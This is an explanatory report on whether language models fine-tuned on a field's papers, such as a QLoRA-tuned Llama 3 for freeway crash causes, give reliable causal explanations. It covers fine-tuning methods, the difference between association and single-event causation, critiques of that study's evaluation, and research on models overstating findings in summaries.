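# Do language models fine-tuned on a field's published papers give reliable causal explanations?

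## What does it mean to train a language model on a field's papers?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies train general-purpose models on enormous collections of text. Researchers in technical fields such as road safety, medicine and fusion physics sometimes train one of these models further on their field's journal articles, hoping to make it more like a specialist. Some then give the model data on a single event, such as a freeway crash, and ask it to explain what caused the event.

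Language models fine-tuned on a field's papers tend to give fluent replies. How much to trust those replies depends partly on how fine-tuning changes the model and partly on what "cause" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Its weights are the numbers (eight billion of them in a fairly small model) that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. If the training text is "the road surface was wet" and the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.2 after the first four words, the loss, or penalty, is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that "wet" becomes more probable in that context. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The loss measures only how much probability the model gave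 to the words that came next, not whether the text is true. Developers call this process pretraining when the training text is a vast body of general writing.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts or examples. In one form, continued pretraining, the model keeps its original training task of predicting every token, but now does so on whole articles. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), for example, one comparison model trained on 30 billion tokens of raw paper text mixed with 20 billion tokens of general educational web text. The general text was there to reduce forgetting, the loss of older abilities during new training.

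The other form, supervised fine-tuning, uses pairs of a prompt and the desired answer. Suppose a paper reports that crashes on a set of freeways were 1.5 times as frequent per mile driven on wet pavement as on dry. A person or another language model has to rewrite this finding as a pair. The prompt might be "How does a wet surface affect how often freeway crashes happen?" and the answer "On the freeways in this study, crashes were 1.5 times as frequent on wet pavement as on dry."

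*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new model design, sets out the loss for both kinds of training. For raw text it is, in words,

L = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(next token | all tokens before it), taken over all N predicted tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same expression, except that the sum and the average cover only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. The model still conditions each prediction on the prompt.

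Some projects use both continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a fusion model trained first on about 1.3 million scientific documents, or 17 billion tokens, and then with supervised fine-tuning. Its general-science scores fell during continued pretraining, mainly because it left more and more questions unanswered, and supervised fine-tuning restored them.

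### LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes more computer memory than most university groups have. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way: freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. The weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. If W₀ is one of these, with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned version is

W = W₀ + BA

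where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training changes only B and A. B starts out as all zeros, so the product BA is zero too and training begins from exactly the original model. (In practice a constant also scales BA.)

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. The method assumes that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into so few numbers. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

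*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the smallest possible version of LoRA, rank 1, has about 3 million trainable numbers for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In the company's many comparisons, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. A few hundred papers condensed into short question-and-answer pairs are a small dataset by these standards, so the size of the matrices probably isn't what limits a model trained on them with LoRA.

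*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) also shrinks the frozen part of the model. It stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 possible values, with a shared scaling constant for each block of weights. The program converts the weights back to 16 bits when it computes with them. Training changes only the matrices B and A, which stay in 16 bits. For a model with 65 billion weights, this cut the memory requirement from over 780 gigabytes to under 48. That fits on one professional graphics card, so a single lab could use the method with one machine. In the paper's tests, the result performed as well as ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning.

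### Asking the model, with or without the papers at hand

Such a model is usually used for zero-shot classification, which means assigning cases to categories without having received labelled examples of the task. The user writes out the case record, meaning the data about one event, as text and asks for the cause. Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Advanced Crash Causation Analysis for Freeway Safety* with a model they had trained on 226 road safety papers. Nobody has to label thousands of crashes first, but this also means there are no labels to check the answers against. Models of this type are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt and can give different outputs when the same prompt is run again, as Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) point out in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*.

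The main alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. When someone asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. According to Guruprakash and Krithika, this is now the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents outside the training data. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it anyway, but readers can at least see the passage. Fine-tuning spreads a finding across millions of weights, with no link back to the paper it came from.

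### Four requirements for a causal explanation

Someone who asks why a crash happened wants the right cause. They also want the explanation to be grounded, meaning that the case record or a source given to the model supports it. They may want it to be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that determined the model's answer. If it cites research, they want citation fidelity, which requires that the cited work exists, is correctly identified, and supports the claim.

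A well-argued, well-referenced answer can still be wrong, as an invented crash illustrates. The record describes a rear-end crash at 11:40 p.m. on a Saturday, in rain, on a wet, straight, unlit stretch of freeway with dense traffic. The striking driver was 22. The record lists the driver's condition as normal and has "no" under both speeding and aggressive driving. An investigator later obtains the phone data and the car's own log, which show that the driver was typing a message when the traffic ahead stopped, and never braked. "Driver inattention" is therefore the reference label, the answer that counts as correct in scoring. The model receives only the record, which contains none of the investigator's evidence.

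Here are four possible answers, each with a citation to a paper. To see which fields of the record affect an answer, the user changes one at a time and reruns the model. This test is rough but usable.

| Answer | Right cause? | Grounded in the record? | Faithful? | Source sound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver inattention. The driver was tired after a double shift. | Yes | No: the record has no field for working hours | No: the answer hangs on "rear-end", which the text leaves out | No: the paper does not exist |
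| Following too closely, in dense traffic on a wet road. | No | Yes: the traffic and the wet road are both there | No: the answer hangs on the driver's age | No: the paper is real but deals with tunnel lighting |
| Alcohol, judging by the late Saturday hour. The car drifted across two lanes before the impact. | No | No: nothing in the record describes drifting | Yes: with the crash moved to Tuesday noon, the answer changes | No: the paper is real but found no effect of the hour |
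| Worn tires. They lengthen stopping distances, and the car could not stop in time. | No | No: the record has no field for tires | No: the answer hangs on the wet surface, which the text leaves out | Yes: the paper exists and reports longer stopping distances |

Several of these failures are hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Each use of the term needs to specify whether the statement is false or, if it is unsupported, which source fails to support it. The double shift may have happened, but it has no support in the case record. The non-existent paper has no support in the literature, and "alcohol" is false.

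The checks also differ in what they require. Anyone with the record can see that it contains nothing about tires. Checking a citation takes time and access to a library, and checking faithfulness takes access to the model. Checking the first column, the one most users care about, is the only check that requires investigating the crash itself.

### Associations, contributing factors and the cause of one crash

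Even if every citation were correct, the papers would not fully answer the user's question. The invented finding about wet pavement is an association, meaning that two things occur together across many crashes and many miles. A contributing factor is a condition that made an event more likely or worse, though it need not be the cause of that particular event. Dense traffic was a contributing factor in the Saturday crash because it made a rear-end collision more likely that night for any driver. A common test for the cause of a single event is the "but for" test, which asks whether the event would still have happened without the factor. If the driver had been watching the road, the Saturday crash presumably would not have happened.

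Several fields have names for this distinction. Philosophers distinguish type causation from token causation, which concerns particular events ("token" here does not mean a unit of text). *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of type causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a guide for courts, distinguishes general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it did so in one person. It says that epidemiology addresses the general question.

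Road safety researchers have also had to choose between two methods. *Methodology of the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (Blower and Campbell, 2005) compares a clinical method, in which experts decide what caused each crash, with a statistical one, which looks for factors that raise the risk across many crashes. The best-known clinical study, in Indiana, used the "but for" test, which counts a factor as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. The study covered only about 420 cases in four years at its most detailed level. Blower and Campbell thought its conclusions could be plausible and useful, but nobody could verify them, because nobody can rerun a crash with one thing changed. The test also counts too many things as causes. If a tire blows out and a car swerves into an oncoming truck, the blowout, the low tire pressure that led to it, the factory that made the tire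 and the presence of the truck all pass the test, so researchers have to use their judgment about how far back to go.

The truck study therefore defined a cause statistically, as any factor that increases the risk of a crash. By that definition, drunk driving is a cause of crashes even though many drunk drivers get home unharmed. The definition is sensible for deciding where to spend a safety budget. But "cause" in the road safety literature can then mean a contributing factor, in this report's terms, and a model trained on that literature learns the word with both meanings mixed together.

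Crash records can also leave it unclear which factors were causes. FMCSA's *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006), from the US regulator of truck safety, gives an example in which an SUV turns left at a stoplight and a wrecker hits it. The investigators coded the SUV driver's failure to look properly as the critical reason, meaning the immediate failure behind the collision. They also coded associated factors, which were alcohol and fatigue for the SUV driver, and a hurried driver, a conversation with a passenger and a defective tail light for the wrecker. Coding an associated factor meant only that it was present, and the investigators did not judge whether it was related to the crash. A model that picks out "alcohol" from such a list is making a causal claim that the investigators did not make, with no more evidence than they had.

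How much can group statistics reveal about one case? *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) works this out for a person who had some exposure and then suffered the outcome. Let RR be the relative risk, the chance of the outcome with the exposure divided by the chance without it, for people like this one. The probability that the exposure caused this person's outcome is then at least

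1 − 1/RR

whenever RR is above 1. With the wet road's ratio of 1.5 this gives one third, and with a ratio of 2 it gives one half. It is only a lower bound. A relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause; it just fails to show that it probably was. For a rare outcome, and a crash on any given trip is rare, the upper bound is 1. So the finding about wet pavement, taken as exactly right, puts the chance that the wet road caused the Saturday crash somewhere between 33% and 100%.

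Even this is the favorable case, because the formula needs a ratio that reflects the effect of the wet surface alone. A published ratio may also reflect darkness, poor visibility or other differences between rainy and dry hours. An experiment could separate these effects, but staging injury crashes would be unethical. Even the best experimental data would typically give a range rather than a single number, according to *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017).

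The car's log showed that the driver in the Saturday crash never braked, so a dry road would have changed nothing. That fact wasn't in the record the model received, and training on more papers about wet pavement wouldn't have supplied it.

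## What did the freeway crash study show?

Abdelrahman and colleagues are a road safety group at the University of Central Florida. UCF SST Lab's *Papers Accepted for TRB 2025* (2024) lists their article on freeway crashes for the annual meeting of the Transportation Research Board, a large US conference. They posted the article as a preprint in May 2025, and no journal version appears to have followed.

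The freeway crash study concluded that language models "effectively identify primary crash causes" and gave four examples: alcohol-impaired driving, speeding, aggressive driving and driver inattention. The first three were already fields in the data the model received. Inattention, the cause the model assigned most often, had no field of its own.

### One hour of training

The authors collected 226 studies of how freeway crashes relate to weather and light, drivers, traffic, and road geometry, all from what they describe as top-ranked journals. They used GPT-4, a large general model from OpenAI, to turn the studies into prompt-and-answer pairs. The smaller model was therefore trained on GPT-4's condensed version of the papers, including any errors in it.

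The smaller model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The authors fine-tuned it with QLoRA for 180 steps, each of which slightly adjusts the matrices QLoRA adds to the model, based on a batch of examples. The run took about an hour on a single graphics card, so almost any university group could afford to repeat it.

The authors write that this training enabled the model "to act as an expert" in identifying possible causes. But they never ran the same crashes through Llama 3 without this training, so the study can't show what the 226 papers contributed. Llama 3's original training data surely included much text about drunk driving and wet roads. The untuned model might have given much the same answers, or better ones if the fine-tuning caused some forgetting.

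The model was also limited in what it could learn from the papers. The researchers say the training data contains analyses of the correlations between various factors and freeway crashes, but they asked the model for the cause of individual crashes.

### What the model received

For each crash, the authors combined data from two sources into one text and asked the model for the cause and an explanation. The crash data came from Signal Four Analytics, Florida's crash database, which draws on police reports. The traffic data came from RITIS, which archives it. The authors list sixteen fields, condensed here.

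| Source | Field | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal Four | Date and time | |
| Signal Four | Crash type | Rear-end, sideswipe and so on |
| Signal Four | Severity | Five levels, from no injury to fatal |
| Signal Four | Light, weather, road surface, alignment (four fields) | For example daylight, rain, wet, curve |
| Signal Four | Speeding-related | Yes or no |
| Signal Four | Related to aggressive driving | Yes or no |
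| Signal Four | Driver's age | |
| Signal Four | Driver's condition | Normal, under the influence of alcohol or drugs, others |
| RITIS | Traffic speed, at the time of the crash and five minutes before (two fields) | High (over 90% of the speed limit), medium (60–90%), low (under 60%) |
| RITIS | Level of service, at the same two times (two fields) | Grades from A (free flow) to F (breakdown) |
| RITIS | Event within one mile | None, road maintenance, congestion, others |

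The traffic data improves on using police fields alone. If traffic was flowing freely five minutes before a rear-end crash and had broken down by the time of the crash, a driver may have met an unexpected queue, which the police fields in this list would not show. But the speed fields describe the traffic on that stretch of road, not the car that crashed. "High" starts at 90% of the speed limit, so a driver keeping pace with "high" speed traffic may be under the limit.

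### Two worked crashes

The study describes two crashes in detail. In the first, the driver was under the influence of alcohol, which the model's answer gave as the main cause. The answer also listed road maintenance, which can narrow the road; darkness and a wet surface, which limit visibility and lengthen stopping distances; and high traffic speed, which makes a collision more severe.

The case record supports nearly all of this. The maintenance is the weakest part, because the field covers anything within a mile, and a road crew most of a mile past the crash site would not have narrowed the road where the driver crashed. Florida's own records could have settled the matter, because the codebook in Bureau of Records' *Florida Traffic Crash Records Database* (2011) includes a field for where in a work zone a crash happened, with values from before the first warning sign to the area where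 the work zone ends.

The second crash was a rear-end collision on a straight, dry road in clear daylight. The driver was 27 and in normal condition, and there was no event nearby. The record had "yes" for both speeding and aggressive driving, and the model's answer gave both as the cause. In the authors' retelling, the explanation described the driver's aggressive behavior as "such as sudden braking or changing lanes without signaling". If the phrase describes what this driver did, it is a hallucination, because the record has only a yes or no for aggressive driving. The phrase could instead be a general explanation of what aggressive driving means, but according to the next clause, these behaviors led to the crash.

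The study calls both analyses "reasonable and consistent", and they mostly are. But someone who had only skimmed the two records would have given the same main causes.

The discussion of these crashes also contains numbered citations, which refer to the reference list at the end of the article. The authors found these sources to support the model's claims, so the citations don't show whether the model can cite anything itself.

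Even the study's citations support its claims only loosely. It cites three works for the claim that alcohol makes a crash much more likely, and three for the claim that speeding and aggressive driving are primary causes of crashes. Two works are cited for both claims, and all four, judging by their titles, are about the severity of crashes or injuries. A severity study usually starts from crashes that have already happened and looks for what made the outcome worse, so its main results can't show that a factor made crashes more frequent. This matters little for the alcohol claim, which nobody doubts. But a model trained on summaries of severity studies could easily learn to treat "makes injuries worse" as "causes crashes".

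### Four stretches of Interstate 4

The researchers then used the model on a larger scale. They found 1,631 crashes in 2023 on Interstate 4 in one district of Florida's transportation department and picked four segments where crashes were especially frequent or severe. The table gives their percentages, with the nearest whole number of crashes in parentheses.

| Segment | Crashes in 2023 | Crashes analyzed | Main causes assigned |
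| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62 | 46 | Inattention 78% (36), risky driving 13% (6) |
| 2 | 34 | 28 | Speeding 43% (12), inattention 36% (10), risky driving 14% (4) |
| 3 | 51 | 27 | Distraction 62% (17), inattention 19% (5), risky driving 11% (3) |
| 4 | 13 | 11 | Speeding 37% (4), fatigue 27% (3), distraction 18% (2) |

The four segments had 160 crashes, and the authors analyzed the 112 that had traffic data. This excluded almost half of the crashes on segment 3. If traffic data is missing more often at certain hours or places, the percentages for that segment could be wrong even if every answer was correct.

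The authors use these results to recommend measures for each segment. For segment 1 they suggest ramp metering, which uses signals to limit the rate at which cars enter the freeway. For segment 2 they suggest speed cameras, more police patrols and speed limits that vary with conditions. They recommend driver assistance systems and electronic message signs for segment 3, and rest areas and barriers or lanes to separate commercial vehicles from other traffic for segment 4. Some of these measures are expensive, and the case for rest areas depends on three crashes that the model attributed to fatigue.

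Several of the more specific findings are based on equally small numbers. The authors report that teenage drivers were involved in 75% of the risky-driving crashes in segment 2, but there were only four such crashes. They conclude that risky behavior is "prevalent among female and teenage drivers", but their list of inputs doesn't include sex. The state's database records it, so they may have added it afterwards. To support the conclusion, they would still need to compare these drivers' share of risky-driving crashes with their share of all crashes or of all miles driven, and they don't.

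### Causes that were already in the record

The model may not have worked out speeding, aggressive driving or alcohol as causes itself, since each has its own field or value in the input. When the record has "yes" under speeding and the answer is "speeding", the model has copied a judgment that was probably a police officer's. According to the crash form manual from FLHSMV, Florida's highway safety department, officers use their own judgment to code the driver actions that may have contributed to a crash. The codes include exceeding the posted speed, driving too fast for conditions, and driving in an erratic, reckless or aggressive manner. Signal Four presumably derives its yes-or-no fields from codes like these.

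The 12 speeding crashes in segment 2 would make a good test. If the same 12 records had "yes" under speeding, the model added no information about speeding. If only five did, the other seven answers need an explanation, and the "high" traffic speed category is an obvious possibility. The researchers had the data for this comparison but don't report it.

A simple rule would make a useful opponent for the model:

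1. If the driver was under the influence, answer "alcohol or drugs".
2. Otherwise, if the record has "yes" for speeding or aggressive driving, answer with that.
3. Otherwise, answer "inattention".

This rule gives the same main cause as the model in both example crashes. It might also reproduce much of the results for segments 1 and 2, where the main causes are inattention, speeding and risky driving. The authors could check this in minutes by running the rule on their 112 crashes. If the rule agreed with the model in, say, 90% of cases, the fine-tuned model's main contribution would be the prose.

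### Causes with no field

The third line of that rule matters most, because the model attributed roughly 70 of the 112 crashes to inattention or distraction, and no input field records either one. The authors mention mobile devices and conversations for segment 1, and phones, navigation systems and talk inside the car for segment 3, but the model had no data on any of these.

One possible exception is the driver's condition, where the authors don't say what "others" covers. The values on the police form include "asleep or fatigued", ill, physically impaired and emotional. If the text passed to the model kept such details, the fatigue crashes in segment 4 may rest on something an officer observed. The 78% in segment 1 is unlikely to have the same support, because the form records distraction in a separate field, "Driver Distracted By". Its codes include electronic communication devices, navigation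 devices, texting and "inattentive".

So the model was probably answering by elimination. If a driver was sober, was not speeding or driving aggressively, and still ran into the car in front, inattention is a sensible guess, and in the invented Saturday crash it would have been correct. But the same record also fits a driver who followed too closely or whose brakes failed. The police form has codes for both, and the model received neither code.

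The 78% figure may be too high. FLHSMV's *Life takes a turn every 44 seconds on Florida's roadways*, a 2024 press release, puts the share of Florida crashes that involve distracted drivers at one in seven, or about 14%. The two numbers are not directly comparable. The department warns that distraction often goes unreported, and segment 1 is a congested stretch of freeway, where a moment's inattention easily leads to a rear-end crash. The true share there could well be several times the state average. Still, a figure more than five times that average should rest on some evidence from the crashes themselves, which the model did not have.

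The evidence may have been available. The state codebook shows that Florida's crash database has included a code for driver distraction since 2011, along with driver actions and vehicle maneuvers. Officers use the distraction code, and a department official quoted by Ocala News attributed 75% of more than 56,000 distracted-driving crashes in one year to inattentive drivers. The full crash reports often contain more detail. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Safety Crash Data Guidance* (2022) recommends pulling the report when an analyst needs to understand the cause better. Reports on more serious crashes include a diagram and the officer's narrative, but the short form for minor crashes requires neither. *Signal4 Analytics for Safety Analysis* (Jacobs, 2024) lists police reports among the downloads available to authorized users of the same database.

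The authors were right that they had no ready-made set of correct causes, and an officer's distraction code would be an imperfect substitute because drivers lie about using their phones. But comparing the model's "inattention" with the officers' code would have shown at least roughly how often the model was guessing, and reading a few dozen crash narratives would have helped resolve the disagreements.

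The study also counts distraction and inattention as separate causes without defining either. It mentions phones and conversations under inattention in segment 1 but under distraction in segment 3. On the police form, "inattentive" is one of the codes for distraction. Adding the two categories gives 78% for segment 1, 36% for segment 2, 81% for segment 3 and 18% for segment 4. Segments 1 and 3, which seemed to have different problems and received different advice, now look almost the same. The apparent difference may come only from which word the model happened to produce.

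The authors' discussion doesn't help to separate them. They argue that slow traffic in segment 1 is monotonous and leads to inattention, that high speeds in segment 2 make inattention more dangerous, and that the straight suburban road in segment 4 causes drivers to lose focus. Each explanation is plausible, but it's hard to think of a road that a similar explanation wouldn't fit.

### Six researchers, six crashes

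The study's main evidence for the quality of the model's answers is a questionnaire. Six traffic safety researchers each judged the model's analysis of six crashes. They were asked whether the cause was reasonable and matched the literature, whether the explanation was reasonable, and whether it was descriptive and clear. The study reports 88.89% agreement with the cause and 86.11% agreement that the explanation was reasonable and clearly supported the cause. It gives no separate result for the third question.

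Six people each judged six crashes, which gives 36 ratings per question, so 88.89% is 32 out of 36 and 86.11% is 31 out of 36. (The second figure could also be 62 out of 72, if the authors pooled the two questions about the explanation.) With so few ratings, the percentages are far less precise than two decimal places suggest. If the 36 ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement on causes would be about 75% to 96%.

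They are not independent, because the same six people rated the same six crashes. If an answer is odd, several raters will object to it together. A common correction divides the number of ratings by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ratings per crash and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same crash. With m = 6 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 36 ratings carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 67% to 97%. This still leaves out the fact that some raters are more lenient than others.

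The small number of crashes is the bigger problem. Even if all six causes were correct and the authors had drawn the crashes at random, the true accuracy could be as low as 54%, by the usual 95% standard. And the sample doesn't seem to have been random. The authors describe the crashes as "similar to and including" their worked examples, in which the record itself contained the cause. If the other four were like that, the questionnaire hardly tested the answers that most need checking, such as the 36 inattention crashes in segment 1.

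The authors give only the total number of disagreements, not how the four disagreements on causes were distributed across the crashes. Four of the six researchers rejected one of the model's six answers if all the disagreements concerned one crash, but at least five researchers accepted every answer if the disagreements were spread over four crashes. The paper also doesn't state whether any of the researchers worked in the authors' lab.

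The task also made it easy for the researchers who rated the model's answers to agree with them. Most experts shown only the record of the Saturday crash would probably accept "following too closely" as a reasonable cause, but it would be the wrong one. The raters also saw the model's answer before giving their own view, and had no investigation results or answers from another model to compare it with, so a generous rater had little reason to reject it.

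The questionnaire supports the conclusion that people who know the field found the model's text plausible, which is a respectable result for a model of this size after an hour of training. It might be enough to justify a trial in which the model drafts explanations for an engineer who has the full crash report open. The authors go much further and write of "accurately pinpointing" the causes of crashes, but the study did not measure accuracy because it had no reference labels.

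### What the group did next

The researchers planned to add engineering handbooks to the training data and to extend the method to intersections. The same lab later worked on intersections, but without the fine-tuning. In *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models*, Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026) cite the freeway study as a sign of what language models can do in crash analysis, but warn that models relying on what they learned in training may produce inaccurate or unsupported output. They use retrieval instead, also objecting that fine-tuning requires a lot of labeled data and computing power.

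Their system recommends safety measures for an intersection, such as a protected left-turn signal. It finds similar intersections in a database, adds statistics on which measures usually go with which kinds of crash, and has a general model choose from a fixed list. The data covers 312 fatal and serious-injury crashes at 115 intersections in two Florida counties. This time, the recommendations could be scored against a reference set of measures for each intersection. On average, 82% of the recommendations were in the reference set, and the system recommended 85% of the measures in that set.

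Uddin and colleagues also compared their system with competing methods, which the freeway study did not do. The best competitor combined several approaches, and 61% of its recommendations matched. The comparison is a little unfair to the competitors, because they always had to recommend five measures, while the average intersection had 3.86 in its reference set. When Uddin and colleagues removed the guidance on how many measures to recommend, their system averaged 5.45 per intersection. Of those, 63% still matched, and coverage was better than any competitor's. The system's advantage seems real, though it is smaller without the guidance.

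This is a much better test than a questionnaire, but it tests agreement with the team's own judgment. The team created the reference sets by reading the crash reports with help from GPT-5.5. The scores reflect how closely the answers match those sets, not whether the measures would prevent crashes or whether the team had the causes right.

The new study, by Uddin and colleagues, does change the source of the causes, taking them from the officers' narratives and the crash diagrams. In one example, the coded fields show only an angle crash in daylight at an intersection with signals. The narrative adds that one driver turned left on a flashing yellow arrow and failed to yield to an oncoming driver who had a green light. While reading the narratives, the team also found and corrected a substantial number of crashes with the wrong code or just "Other" in fields such as crash type and lighting.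 The records came from Signal Four, the same database used in the freeway study, where the model's input included crash type and light condition but no narratives.

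## What is lost between an article and a training example?

The model in the freeway crash study was fine-tuned on prompt-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 made from 226 papers. Reducing an article to a few such pairs leaves out nearly everything. Most of that loss is harmless, but qualifications are the easiest thing to drop, because a sentence about a finding usually reads better without them.

In an invented abstract, freeway crashes were 1.5 times as frequent on wet pavement as on dry pavement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.0. The study was observational, so darkness and poor visibility may explain part of the difference. Each answer below loses one piece of this information.

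| Lost | Answer in the training pair | Effect on later explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect size | On these freeways, crashes are more frequent on wet pavement. | A weak factor looks the same as a strong one |
| Population | Crashes are 1.5 times as frequent on wet roads. | The model applies a freeway result to city streets |
| Uncertainty | On these freeways, the ratio is 1.5. | The model treats a rough estimate as exact |
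| Type of claim | On these freeways, wet pavement causes 50% more crashes. | The model blames the surface for what darkness may have done |

The interval matters because the chance that the wet road caused a given crash depends on the risk ratio (RR). By the formula 1 − 1/RR, that chance is at least 9% if the ratio is 1.1 and at least 50% if it is 2.0. If the training answer omits the interval, the example doesn't train the model to give one.

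Language models can turn an association into a causal claim when they summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give examples from medicine in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. In one, researchers reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

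In a trial in young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. This description omits the doses, the placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety that is not in the researchers' quoted conclusion.

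### How often do summaries overreach?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity or a specific group ("75% of the patients" becomes "patients"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. The table gives their counts for 100 medical abstracts. In the accuracy prompt, they told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

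| Text | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

GPT-4 Turbo is probably the closest of these to the model that wrote the freeway pairs. Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. On the full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by human experts.

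These counts measure grammar, and some of the changes are harmless. Writing that coffee "does not" rather than "did not" cause extra heartbeats will rarely mislead anyone. But none of the three categories covers changing an association into a cause, and Peters and Chin-Yee list the diabetes example above as a change of tense. Their study therefore gives no rate for the error that matters most in a causal explanation.

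Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the models of late 2026. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports the closest test, which asked current OpenAI and Anthropic models whether particular research questions had already been studied. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, the models described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question 43 times, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the same models checked the cited papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. This is a different kind of overstatement, about how much of a question a paper covers, but the result suggests that newer models can recognize a paper's limits and still leave them out of their ordinary prose.

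A pipeline that builds training examples from abstracts may start with stronger claims than the full articles make. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each part of an article stated the main result. The discussion section got the lowest rating in six of eight journals. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. All eight journals came from one publisher and one model did all the rating, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

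Abstracts may also be getting more assertive. *SciZoom* (2026), a dataset for testing scientific summaries, reports that hedging language in machine learning abstracts has fallen by 22.8% since ChatGPT appeared. One explanation is that authors use language models to polish their text, which removes words like "may". If road safety authors do the same, their abstracts will have lost some of their caution before a pipeline processes them.

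### Finding the causal claims

To write a correct pair about a cause, a model first has to recognize which sentences make a causal claim. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts. Of these, 3,945 contain at least one causal claim, with 6,491 cause-and-effect pairs in all. The annotators followed strict rules, counting "can increase stroke risk" as causal but not "may increase stroke risk" or a mere association.

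In the first task, a model had to flag passages that contain a causal claim. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contain one, recall is the share of causal passages that the model flags, and F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1. The last row shows the scores for a program that flags every passage.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMedBERT, a small classifier trained on half of the passages | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
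| Llama 3.3 70B, best prompt | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best prompt | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Flagging every passage | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the general models that received only a prompt, yet seven in ten of the passages it flagged contained no causal claim. Many of these presumably reported associations or made hedged statements. After fine-tuning, the 8B model, which is closely related to the one in the freeway study, did worse than a program that flags every passage. Fine-tuning raised the scores of three of the five small models and lowered the other two, but all five used the same untuned settings, so this result may be weak evidence of what careful fine-tuning could do. PubMedBERT found 84% of the passages with an explicit causal marker such as "leads to", but only 50% of those where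 the reader has to infer the causal claim from the wording.

The second task used only the causal passages and asked for the cause and the effect. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, got an F1 of 0.68 when a close match in meaning was enough, and 0.24 when the words had to match exactly. Most often it got only one half of a pair right. It also reversed some pairs, such as giving chronic pain as the cause of acid reflux when the text had the reverse. It invented others, such as adverse reactions causing diarrhea, from a passage in which antimicrobial drugs caused adverse reactions.

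Kunle-John and colleagues tested only open models, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 would probably do better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model preserves effect sizes, because the team removed every passage that contained a number to simplify the annotation. The labels also follow the authors' wording, whatever the design of their study, so a perfect extractor would copy any overclaiming in the originals. For example, one passage counts as causal because its authors wrote that sexual victimization "significantly increased the likelihood" of a psychosis diagnosis.

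Some older training data even labels associations as causes and effects. For *Causality extraction from medical text using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Gopalakrishnan, Garbayo and Zadrozny (2024) had people mark causes and effects in guidelines on diabetes in pregnancy. In one reference example, the text says that the condition "has also been associated with" later health problems, and the annotators labelled the condition "cause" and the problems "effect". A model trained on these labels will learn to treat "associated with" as equivalent to "causes".

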